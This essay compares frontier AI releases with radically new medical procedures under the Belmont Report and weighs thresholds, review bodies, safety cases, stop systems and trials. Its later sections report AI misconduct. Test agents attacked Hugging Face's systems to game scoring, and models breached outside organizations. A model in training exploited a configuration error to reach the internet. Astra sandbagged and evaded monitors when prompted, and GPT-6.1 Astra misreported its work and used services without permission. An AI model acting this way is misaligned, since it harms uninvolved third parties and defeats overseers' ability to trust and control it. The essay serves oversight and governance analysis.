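Few off-label uses are radically new, since the doctor already knows something about the drug from its approved use. But some come close, such as using an untried combination of drugs, giving a much higher dose, or giving a drug with serious risks to a far larger and healthier group of patients. The Belmont Report's call for early formal study makes the most sense for these uses.

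Prescribing fen-phen was innovative in 1992 but customary by 1996, and no large trial took place in between. The Belmont Report's call for formal research covers radically new procedures, so it could not apply to fen-phen once the combination was customary. A formal study would have been most valuable during those years, but without a record of why doctors were prescribing the two drugs, it was hard to see how quickly the combination was spreading.

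## Is a new frontier AI capability like a radically new procedure?

The Belmont Report tells medical practice committees to insist on formal research. In a footnote to that sentence, the commissioners say that the problems of social experimentation "may differ substantially from those of biomedical and behavioral research". They decline to make policy on it and leave it to a successor body.

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, which can write text and computer code and carry out long tasks on a computer. Releasing a new model to millions of people is closer to a social experiment than to a surgical operation, so nobody can claim that the commissioners' rule already covers it. Whether a similar rule should cover it depends on how alike the two cases are. Two of the commission's background papers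 from the 1970s raised some of the difficulties.

### Bystanders and computers

Richard Tropp wrote about the social research that HEW funded. HEW's 1974 regulation protected the subjects of an experiment, and its drafters had medicine in mind. Tropp pointed out that a social experiment can also harm people whom the researcher never meets. He gave four examples:

- If enough families in a neighbourhood receive an experimental housing allowance, rents may rise for their neighbours.
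- If enough people in a town receive an experimental income supplement, wages may rise or fall. Local employers lose money in the first case and competing workers in the second.
- A new pattern of police patrols may push some crime into another neighbourhood.
- An experimental health insurance scheme may help its members to buy a scarce treatment. Somebody outside the scheme may then be unable to afford it, and die.

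Tropp suggested that HEW extend its protections to these non-participants at risk. Some of the department's lawyers objected that HEW owed non-participants no legal duty and would expose itself to new lawsuits. Tropp replied that the courts had not yet faced the question and that the commissioners could recommend protections beyond existing law. But he also saw a danger in defining harm too broadly. If people could claim injury merely as members of a racial, religious or community group, reviews of controversial studies would turn into political fights.

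The final report doesn't include Tropp's new category. The commissioners accept in Part C that research may affect families and society at large, but say that effects on the subject will normally carry special weight. Another footnote concerns medical practice that affects other people, such as vaccination and blood donation, but its examples are all of people who benefit. The commissioners don't discuss an innovation that helps a patient and harms a stranger, perhaps because surgeons rarely have one to offer. (A pig kidney that passed a virus to the patient's family would be an exception.)

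In his July 1975 paper, Robert Levine suggested that the commission might consider the ethical and regulatory implications of computer systems that might order tests for a patient, or choose and carry out a treatment, without "consulting" a physician. He also asked when new kinds of health worker, such as the physician's assistant, had stopped being experimental and become routine. He didn't settle either issue. Later in the paper, he compared social scientists who influence public policy to a doctor whose patient is society. Perhaps in some cases, he wrote, "it is society that we ought to offer the opportunity to give informed consent", but he didn't explain how society could give it.

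### A model and what it can do

A model's release is different from its capabilities, which are the things it can do. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. Earlier models could presumably do much of what people use Astra for, only less well. But with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI says that this makes Astra its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and that it strengthened its protections in response.

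A capability can cause concern before a model's release. In August, Axios reported in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that OpenAI was pausing parts of its work on Astra, perhaps the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. A new use can also appear after release. On 29 September, OpenAI added information about "dots", always-on agents powered by the same model, according to its change log for Astra (OpenAI, 2026). An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out tasks with little supervision. Like off-label use of a drug, dots are a new use of an existing product.

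Some capabilities may escape notice altogether. In the doctoral thesis *Prototype Ethics* (Delft University of Technology), Mollen (2025) warns that laboratory tests may cover only the abilities researchers already know about. Larger models sometimes do things that smaller ones could not, though researchers disagree about whether these abilities appear suddenly or only seem to, partly because of how researchers measure performance.

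A single capability is therefore more like an operation than a whole model is. A surgeon may use a surgical robot to perform a radically new procedure, but a hospital does not perform one by buying the robot. The table compares an operation, a model and a capability, using Astra's cyber ability as the example capability.

| | Radically new operation | Release of a frontier model | Ability to find and exploit security flaws |
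|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | A surgeon and her team | The developer, then millions of users | Anyone with access, perhaps through an agent working unattended |
| Who is meant to benefit | One patient | Users, the developer and society in general | People who defend computer systems |
| Who consents | The patient | Users, by accepting the terms of service | The user, but not the owner of a system that the user attacks |
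| Who else may be harmed | Usually nobody | People whose jobs, schools or courts change | Anyone who depends on the attacked system |
| Whether use can be stopped | Yes, for the next patient | Yes, while the developer alone runs the model | The same, but nobody can undo a completed theft of data |
| Who learns from it | The surgeon, and others if she publishes | Mainly the developer | The developer and defenders, but also attackers |
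| What a failure looks like | Injury or death of a patient | Often many small errors spread over many people | Possibly serious damage to many systems at once |

The biggest differences concern consent and harm to others. A patient who agrees to an untested operation accepts most of the risk himself, while someone who uses Astra to break into a hospital's computers endangers patients who never agreed to it.

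AI is in some ways easier to stop than a new medical procedure. *The Need for Governance by Experimentation*, an article about biofuels, observes that calling a technology an experiment implies that people can cancel it, adjust it or withdraw from it. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can restrict it for every user, whereas a surgeon can't easily remove an implant. But if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone who has copied them can keep using it. Mollen adds that an organization that only pays for access can stop using a faulty model but can't repair it. He also argues that a language model is harder than a car to redesign in response to a particular fault. That is a fair point about the model itself, but developers can still add filters or limit the tools it can use.

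Outsiders may be at risk even before a release. OpenAI says it paused some training for two weeks after what it calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which agents it was testing broke into another AI company's systems. In surgery, by contrast, the preclinical stage involves no patients and would not normally be expected to harm outsiders.

### Is the public taking part in an experiment?

Linnet Taylor of Tilburg University thinks so. In *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, she calls generative AI an extreme case of unregulated experimentation, with no formal mechanism for considering potential harms. She describes it as the latest in a series of such experiments. Organizations have tested biometric and payment systems in refugee camps, and mobile providers have offered their African customers to firms that wanted to try out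 financial applications. Software companies keep products in "continual beta" and watch people use them. Students have already used generative AI to cheat in exams, and lawyers have used it and cited cases that don't exist. Taylor complains that much regulation makes individuals responsible for AI safety when they are the subjects of the experiment.

Taylor's claim that the public is exposed to new AI capabilities is more convincing than the claim that releasing them is an experiment. The Belmont Report defines research by its purpose, so a chatbot released mainly to win customers may not count as research. But the commissioners' call for formal study applies to radically new procedures that are not yet research. A release that affects many people and teaches outsiders little is more like innovative practice than a clinical trial. Taylor's complaint therefore still has force even if the release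 is not an experiment.

Some of what companies do is clearly research. Mollen considers four reasons for holding it to weaker rules than university research: it is less risky, it takes place in different surroundings, it has different goals, and its researchers have different professional duties. He rejects the first because some company research is dangerous, as when an experimental self-driving car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian. He rejects the next two because both kinds of researcher may work in public places and have commercial aims. He admits that his argument about professional duties is inconclusive, which matters because doctors' duties to their patients are one of the main differences between medicine and AI.

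Unequal rules also make review easier to avoid. Researchers at Facebook once changed how many positive and negative posts some users saw, without their knowledge, to find out whether this affected the mood of the users' own posts. Academics at Cornell University worked on the study and applied to their IRB, which decided that it didn't need to review the work because Facebook had collected the data independently. Mollen points out that others could use this route to avoid review deliberately, though he doesn't accuse the Cornell researchers of trying to.

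Extending the usual rules to every company would not be enough, because many of the rules only work if researchers know who their subjects are. Researchers must identify subjects before they can ask for consent, let them withdraw or give vulnerable people extra protection. Mollen contrasts Facebook, which could identify its users, with Dutch police who tested surveillance technology on a busy nightlife street. He quotes two scholars who argue that "if one can manipulate millions, then one can consent millions". Asking for consent works for people with accounts, but a developer can't know in advance whose computers a user will attack. An employee or a visitor to a government office may also have no practical way to avoid a model the institution has adopted.

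The European Union's AI Act has the same difficulty. Under Article 60, a developer may test certain high-risk systems in real-world conditions if, among other things, it submits a plan, limits the length of the test, obtains the subjects' informed consent and makes sure that people can reverse or disregard the system's decisions. These conditions work well for a trial with known participants, but a developer can't obtain consent from people nobody can identify.

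### Sixteen conditions for an experiment on society

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposes rules that don't depend on everyone's consent. He calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience using it to judge its risks and benefits easily. He starts from a dilemma described by David Collingridge. While a technology is new, people can still change it but don't know what it will do to society. By the time they know, it may be too well established to change. High-dose chemotherapy for breast cancer presented much the same problem.

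Van de Poel proposes introducing the technology gradually, watching its effects and making changes. He rejects individual consent as a requirement because the people affected are hard to find, any one of them could veto a benefit to everyone else, and the information they would need may not exist. Instead, he sorts the rules in the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the American regulations by the ethical principles behind them, and adapts them to technology.

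His final list has 16 conditions. Before introducing a technology, people should exhaust other reasonable ways to learn about its risks, such as laboratory tests, and have reason to expect social benefits. They should contain the risks, expand in deliberate steps, monitor the results while protecting privacy, and be able and willing to change course or stop. They should avoid locking society into the technology or weakening its ability to cope with surprises. Somebody must be clearly responsible for each part of the work.

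The other conditions concern the people affected. They should be informed, have some influence over the experiment and be able to withdraw. Vulnerable people should be left out, get extra protection or particularly benefit. The hazards and benefits should be shared fairly, and any harm should be reversible or, if it isn't, compensated. Democratically legitimized bodies should approve the experiment.

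Democratic approval comes closest to putting into practice Levine's suggestion that society give informed consent. Van de Poel recognizes that a majority could approve an experiment that sacrifices a few people, and he relies on the conditions about influence, withdrawal and fairness to prevent this. But someone who never uses Astra can't withdraw from the risk of being attacked with it, and has to depend on containment, a say in the collective decision, and compensation afterwards. OpenAI judged Astra against its own framework, and however carefully it did so, that isn't democratic approval.

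Van de Poel's condition on benefits is too weak for dangerous capabilities. He requires only that some social benefit be expected, not that the expected benefits outweigh the risks, because nobody knows enough about a new technology to calculate the balance. Developers can nearly always expect some social benefit, so this condition will rarely stop anything. That leaves the conditions on containment and gradual expansion to limit the risk, and they don't specify how much risk is acceptable.

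*Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* applies the framework to AI at work and notes that people don't always use technologies as engineers intended, which is another reason to keep monitoring them after release.

### No patient and no doctor

An obvious objection to the comparison is that a new AI model has no patient. A surgeon may depart from accepted practice because her patient is dying and nothing else has worked. A developer usually can't identify anyone in that position.

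This objection strengthens the case for early study more than it weakens it. The dying patient was the strongest reason for letting doctors use a new procedure before a trial. When no patient is dying, a delay is easier to justify. Delay still has a downside, since people who defend computer systems could use Astra to find flaws before attackers do, but that has to be weighed against the risk of helping the attackers.

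The lack of a fiduciary duty is a more serious difference. A doctor must put her patient's interests ahead of her own, while a company's ordinary duties to its customers are much weaker. Euronews (2026) quotes OpenAI's earlier charter as saying "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", and contrasts this with the company's 2026 principles, under which society must contend with "each successive level of AI capability". But even the earlier promise differed from a doctor's duty, because humanity includes both the customer and people the customer might harm, and their interests can conflict.

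Rules that depend on a doctor's loyalty to one patient therefore don't transfer to AI. For example, it would make little sense to let a developer skip formal study because it sincerely meant to help its users. The commissioners left much to the medical profession's judgement, but there is less reason to trust the judgement of a company that has no comparable duty to the people at risk.

Defenders of ordinary commercial practice can also say that companies have always released products, found the faults and improved them. This works well for most software, because a typical fault is a nuisance that the company can fix in the next version. But being a commercial product doesn't make it safe to wait for customers to find the problems. Drugs are commercial products too, and manufacturers must test them before sale.

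### The argument for gradual deployment

OpenAI initially withheld GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared malicious use. The Decoder reports that those fears proved overblown, and that the episode led to the company's strategy of "iterative deployment", or releasing models in succession. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's reasoning in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. Developers could only rehearse for a single jump from AI that solves toy problems to AI that changes the world. If AI instead improves through a series of systems, they can make each one safer by learning from the last, and society has time to adapt.

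Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, adds a political argument in *Our principles*. He warns that a small group could end up holding power over the technology, and he sees wide access as a way to prevent this.

The argument about learning has support. Mollen agrees that laboratory tests can't show how a model will perform in a school or a government office, and describes trials in both. New York City's public schools tried models for planning lessons, and Britain's education department tried ChatGPT for comparing training plans. *Editors’ Overview*, the introduction to a collection on experiments with technology, summarizes a similar idea from the philosopher Viola Schiaffonati, who distinguishes controlling a technology by anticipating what it will do from controlling it after it has entered society. Caution can also be excessive, as it was with GPT-2.

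But OpenAI's reasoning depends on each step being small enough that experience with one model is a good guide to the next. That may be true of most abilities but not every one. If a model can suddenly break into systems that its predecessors couldn't, the predecessors' safety record provides little evidence about that danger.

The word "gradual" can also mislead, because OpenAI means small increases in capability from one model to the next, whereas surgeons who follow the IDEAL framework gradually increase the number of patients who receive the same procedure. A company could improve its models in small steps and still release each one to millions of people at once. Van de Poel's condition about expanding in deliberate steps would rule out such a release for a risky capability.

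Deployment by itself also doesn't ensure that anybody learns. Levine argued that doctors learn faster from a new treatment if they set up its uses as research, and the same should hold for AI. Developers see far more of how people use their models than outsiders do, and Mollen worries that companies will keep this knowledge to themselves and study the questions that suit their business. Gradual deployment is a good reason not to hold back every model for a long trial, but it does little to justify releasing a dangerous capability without one, since the first problem to appear might be a disaster.

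### What each comparison would require

There are three plausible ways to apply the commissioners' rule to AI. One is to accept the analogy in full and ask for early formal study of every radically new capability. Another is to ask for it only when the capability can seriously harm outsiders. A third is to treat AI as social experimentation, which the commissioners set aside, and use conditions like van de Poel's. The table shows how each approach would treat four capabilities, assuming that each capability is new.

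| New capability | Full analogy | Only if outsiders are at risk | Social experimentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better translation | Formal study, if the improvement is radical | Ordinary release | Gradual introduction and monitoring |
| Treating patients without consulting a doctor | Formal study | Outside the rule, since the patient bears the main risk | Gradual introduction, with approval and protection for patients |
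| Writing student essays that teachers can't detect | Formal study | Unclear, because the harm is to schools and other students | Public approval and monitoring of the effects on education |
| Finding and exploiting security flaws | Formal study | Formal study | Public approval, containment and compensation |

Applying the analogy in full would require too much formal study, since even harmless improvements would need it if they were new enough. A customer who dislikes a new translation tool, for example, can stop using it. The term "radically new" is also no clearer in computing than in surgery.

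Limiting the rule to outsiders focuses it on people who have no such choice. This reasoning is closer to Tropp's than to that of the commissioners, who were concerned with patients. Its weakness is the case of a computer that treats patients on its own, which Levine foresaw. But a hospital can apply the Belmont Report to that case directly, without an analogy, because it involves a patient and a new treatment.

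Social experimentation is the best description of a whole model's release. It covers slow changes to schools, courts and jobs, which may never produce an identifiable victim. But public approval of every release would be slow and contentious. Tropp reported that managers of social programmes dreaded setting up a review board for each local branch of Head Start, a preschool programme, merely because it departed from established methods. They expected community groups to fight for control of the boards. AI companies and their critics would probably fight at least as hard.

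The most reasonable approach is to treat a release as a social experiment and to reserve early formal study for capabilities that could seriously harm outsiders. For Astra, that would mean introducing the model gradually and monitoring its effects on society, but formally studying its cyber ability before many people could use it. The always-on agents would need a separate assessment, because letting a model work unattended may change the risk to outsiders even if the model is the same.

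## What would early formal study of an AI capability require?

The Belmont Report outlines a form of early formal study that needs a trigger, a committee and a protocol. AI developers have rough equivalents of each for the capabilities most likely to harm outsiders. They have defined the trigger more precisely than surgeons have, but they still do most of the reviewing themselves.

### Thresholds instead of "radically new"

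A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator has decided in advance to require extra safeguards or review. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two, High and Critical. The company does not release a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At Critical, it must also do this during development, even if it does not plan to release the model.

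For cybersecurity, OpenAI classes a model as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy similarly ties stronger safeguards to specific dangerous abilities, such as helping people make biological weapons.

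These thresholds depend on danger rather than novelty, so a much better translation tool would not reach them. The company also wrote them down before it had a model to judge. But it decides for itself what "sufficiently" means, and an outsider can't tell in advance how much remaining risk it will accept.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It extended its strictest monitoring to the model then, and concluded only on 1 September that Astra had reached the threshold. This was the right order, because if the company had waited for proof, it would have gathered it while the model was under weaker controls.

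The measurements are less reliable than the definition. Astra scored 100 percent on an existing test of its ability to turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on the new test than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two flaws that nobody had known about.

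A model may also score lower than it could. When researchers pushed Astra to evade their monitors, OpenAI found that the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. There is no sign that it did so uninstructed. Still, a threshold based on test scores depends on the assumption that the model is performing as well as it can.

Developers also usually learn what a model can do after they have trained it. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, have proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set limit, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Developers can forecast perplexity fairly well before a large training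 run, so it could give earlier warning than a test of the finished model. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published. Perplexity also can't show whether a model is good at breaking into computers, so the company would combine it with other tests.

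### Who can stop a release

OpenAI's main reviewers are its own executives. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends safeguards, and senior management can accept or reject its recommendations. A board committee oversees those decisions, and OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee could delay a release. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI says it requires a safety review before a model moves from isolated research to use by employees, and another before public release. It says only that the advisory group and the board committee may be involved.

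In-house review does sometimes stop a product. In September OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. According to the Wall Street Journal's report, quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less honest with users about what it had done than GPT-6 Astra was, and it sometimes continued a task or used outside services without asking permission. But these faults would have annoyed customers as well as endangering other people, and Altman described the decision as normal business. The company's reviewers would face a harder test with a capability that customers want and outsiders have reason to fear.

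In September Altman also promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out the terms:

- **Apollo Research** will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encouraged models to subvert their safeguards, and whether OpenAI would notice if they did.
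- **METR**, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets scores for its results. METR had proposed a broader survey.
- **Transluce** will review the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot on the company's premises.
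- **Goodfire** will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

The assessors have much narrower access than employees do. They can't read OpenAI's internal messages and can freely interview only employees OpenAI has approved, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). They may publish, but OpenAI can remove confidential information first. Apollo says OpenAI can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and that Apollo may explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way.

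Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired see the arrangement as a retreat from Altman's promise. OpenAI replies that such assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to make them deeper. The researchers have a grievance, but the published terms support their view. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Such checking is closest to the job the commissioners gave medical practice committees.

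Governments have played a smaller part so far. The UK AI Security Institute tests models that developers agree to share, but has no legal power to keep a model off the market. Illinois law requires outside auditors, but they report on a company and do not license its models for release.

| Reviewer | What it examines | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Safeguards for dangerous capabilities | No, it makes recommendations |
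| OpenAI's senior management | Those recommendations | Yes |
| OpenAI's board committee | Management's decisions | It can delay one, by OpenAI's account |
| Embedded assessors | Agreed parts of training and testing | No, but they can publish |
| UK AI Security Institute | Models that developers share | No |
| Courts | Cases that somebody brings | Possibly |

The last row has real examples. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties have approved its safeguards. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has also sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Lawsuits are a poor substitute for review because they usually begin after the harm has occurred.

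An IRB has to approve a trial, but nobody outside an AI company has to approve a dangerous capability before release. OpenAI has called for international safety standards, but NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* notes that these would not automatically make review before release mandatory. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027. It may produce better rules, but it would have the same weakness as a hospital committee if the companies it reviewed also controlled it.

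### Safety cases and research protocols

On 28 September, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers be required to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other dangerous industries have long used safety cases. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

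卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes a proposal with a fairly specific procedure. The training team explains how it will discourage bad behaviour, contain the model and monitor it. Another employee then writes a dissent, looking for flaws in the argument, and the team has to respond. The head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist review the result, and any one of them can veto the training run. If a serious incident still happens, the company should tell affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish its findings after investigating.

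Investigators write a research protocol to answer a question and should be content with either answer. A team writing a safety case, by contrast, starts with the answer it wants, that the run is safe enough, and may look mainly for evidence in favour. Requiring a dissent is a good remedy, even though its author works for the same company. Mowshowitz would also count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even when the safeguards stop it. That seems right, since near misses are usually more common than disasters and people can learn the same lesson from them.

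The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of a model inside or outside the company. They are like rules for a new operation that cover laboratory work but not the first patient. Safety cases can also cover a model in use. Britain's AISI describes how incident responders could return to the safety case written for a public release and judge whether the existing safeguards are still adequate.

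### Limited access and stopping rules

Restricted access is the stage that looks most like a small first trial. OpenAI released Astra widely but planned to give its advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers first, and then to more people who defend computer systems. This resembles the early IDEAL stages, in which a few surgeons perform an operation before others take it up.

However, a surgeon can't perform an operation they have never learned, whereas every Astra user has a model that contains the restricted ability, so the restriction works only as long as the safeguards do. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick its models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI deliberately made the tests difficult, and it has other filters behind the refusals. Even so, more people may have access to a capability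 than the developer has authorized.

Limited access is also not yet formal study. When OpenAI announced the plan, it did not state a question for the testers to answer or a result that would justify admitting more of them. If the testers reported every failure to someone independent, and OpenAI published its criteria for expanding access in advance, the arrangement would meet the commissioners' description of research. These steps would take few resources compared with the safeguards the company has already built.

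OpenAI has made more progress on stopping rules. In August, after the Hugging Face incident, it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If the alert concerned a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. A model could therefore have kept acting for about an hour. The monitoring added an estimated 20 percent to the cost of the computing it covered.

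The company has since built a central system called Control Room, which can stop a model within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that an automatic monitor can also trigger the stop. If Control Room fails, the models it controls stop too. Any research task that uses a model as an agent must now have an approved safety case.

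This is much faster than in surgery, where a committee may wait 12 weeks to see how a patient does, and it needs to be because an agent can do a great deal in an hour. But a rule that stops a run after an alert protects only against problems that the monitors detect. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the internal monitors when researchers asked it to carry out sabotage.

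### What medicine already expects of AI

In 2022, Baptiste Vasey and colleagues, including Peter McCulloch, a founder of the IDEAL framework, published DECIDE-AI, a guideline for the early clinical study of AI. It covers small-scale studies of systems that help clinicians make decisions, at the stage when the systems first affect the care of real patients. Under the guideline, researchers should report which version of the system they used and any changes to it during the study, who the users were and how they were trained, how often users followed the system's advice, what errors occurred, and whether users improved with practice.

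Most of these items would transfer easily to other uses of AI. For example, a study of security staff using Astra should record the model version, the tools it had, and how quickly the staff learned to use it. Otherwise readers could not separate the model's effect from the effect of the staff getting better at using it.

DECIDE-AI is a reporting guideline. It specifies what researchers should report if they do a study, but doesn't require anyone to do one. Its outcomes also concern the system's users and their patients, so researchers could follow every item and still report nothing about bystanders.

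### The trial of laboratory novices

In February 2026 Hong and colleagues published one of the few randomized trials of a potentially dangerous AI capability. It tested whether AI models help people without laboratory training do biological work that could be misused. The models had done well on written biology tests, but those tests did not measure whether they could help someone work at a bench.

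The researchers registered their plan in advance and ran the trial from June to August 2025. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with AI models or with the internet but no AI. The main outcome was completing a connected set of laboratory tasks, which 5.2 percent of the AI group and 6.6 percent of the internet group did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and the researchers' later analysis suggested a modest benefit from AI, though the data were also compatible with no benefit.

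The percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the trial can't rule out that AI raised the completion rate by about six percentage points, which would nearly double it. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling, the researchers would have needed more than 300 people in each group. The result is reassuring about large effects, but a moderate effect is still possible and could matter if very many people had access to the models.

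Timing is the more serious problem. The trial was well designed, but it tested models from mid-2025. About eight months passed between the first participants and publication, and developers had released newer models by then. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after announcing that it might be Critical. If researchers had begun a similar trial of Astra on the day of the announcement and worked at the same speed, they would have published in about April 2027.

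The surgeons' worry is that testing too crude a version of an operation may lead doctors to abandon a useful one. The same mistake is more dangerous with AI, because an early trial of a hazardous capability may lead people to think that later models are safe.

Researchers could reduce the delay without giving up randomization. They could write the protocol, obtain ethics approval and train the staff once, then repeat the trial with new participants whenever a much more capable model appeared. The developer could give researchers the model before release and hold back the risky capability until the first results came in. Recruiting and observing people would still take weeks or months. That delay is reasonable when a mistake could kill people, but too long for every update of every model, so researchers would need quicker tests to identify which models need a trial.

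### When the test itself does the harm

Early study is supposed to confine the risks of a new procedure to a few people who have agreed to take them. In 2026, some tests of AI models instead put people at risk who had not agreed to it.

The Hugging Face incident happened in July, during a cybersecurity evaluation that the company had no part in. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to understand how the test would be scored. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organizations during misconfigured evaluations. The people whose systems were attacked were non-participants at risk, in Richard Tropp's sense, and nobody could have asked for their consent because nobody expected to involve them.

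The hardest objection to applying the commissioners' rule to AI is that the testing can itself be dangerous. To find out what a model can do, testers often have to run it without the safeguards that customers get, which is when it is most dangerous. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes its production safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. Running only a few tests doesn't keep the danger small either, because a model may reach any computer connected to the internet during a single evaluation.

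Better containment is an obvious requirement, but strengthened controls can still fail. OpenAI tightened its research systems in August because of an incident in July. On 20 September, a model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. A monitor caught the September incident, which was much less serious than the July one. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to escape so that it can find gaps in its containment.

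Models may also become less inclined to break out. In simulations based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 percent of tests, and OpenAI reports that Astra never did. As with a surgeon whose patients have all survived so far, this record only sets an upper bound on the true rate of attacks. GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorized tasks, so developers can't assume each model will behave better than the last.

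Isolation also makes an evaluation less realistic, because people use agents on the open internet. OpenAI says that an evaluation is most useful when it resembles real use. Some of the most useful evidence came from failures outside the laboratory. The company paused internal use of another model after incidents and turned those incidents into new tests. Models that improved on the tests also behaved more safely in practice.

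Early study is therefore not automatically the cautious choice, but releasing a dangerous capability untested would be no safer, because the public would face the same model with more users and less monitoring. An IRB would be the wrong body to review a test of such a capability, because it mainly protects the people enrolled in a study. The biosafety committees that approve work with dangerous microbes are a better model, because they ask whether the laboratory can contain an accident before they consider what the experiment might teach. For AI, a reviewer outside the company should determine whether the company can contain an accident before anyone turns the safeguards off.

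### Responsibility for uses nobody tested

A developer can test only some of the uses people will find for a general-purpose model. The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility for how an AI system is used between providers, who develop it and put it on the market, and deployers, who use it in their work. Under the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which have yet to take effect, the provider must assess the dangers of the system's intended use and of any reasonably foreseeable misuse. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, have competent people oversee the system, monitor how it works and report serious incidents.

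Suppose a hospital uses an ordinary chatbot to decide which emergency patients doctors should see first. The Act classifies emergency triage as high-risk. If the developer never intended the chatbot for this, the hospital has changed the chatbot's purpose and takes on the duties of a provider, including the risk assessment. The original developer must give the hospital information and help, unless the developer had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

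American law on off-label drugs is much more lenient, because a doctor who finds a new use for a drug doesn't take on the manufacturer's duty to prove that it works. The European rule is better in principle, since somebody must always examine the new use. But the hospital may lack both the skill and the access to test the model properly, and the developer can avoid helping by adding a sentence to its terms. If a nurse has started using the chatbot on her own, the hospital's managers may not even know about it.

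Dangerous capabilities come under separate rules. The developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" must evaluate the model and reduce such risks, whatever use customers intend. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies the company's process for doing so to released models and, in some cases, to internal models that might circumvent oversight. OpenAI therefore couldn't excuse a failure to evaluate Astra's cyber ability by saying it never intended anyone to use the model to attack a hospital. The hospital's patients would have to seek compensation under other laws, because the Act doesn't provide it.
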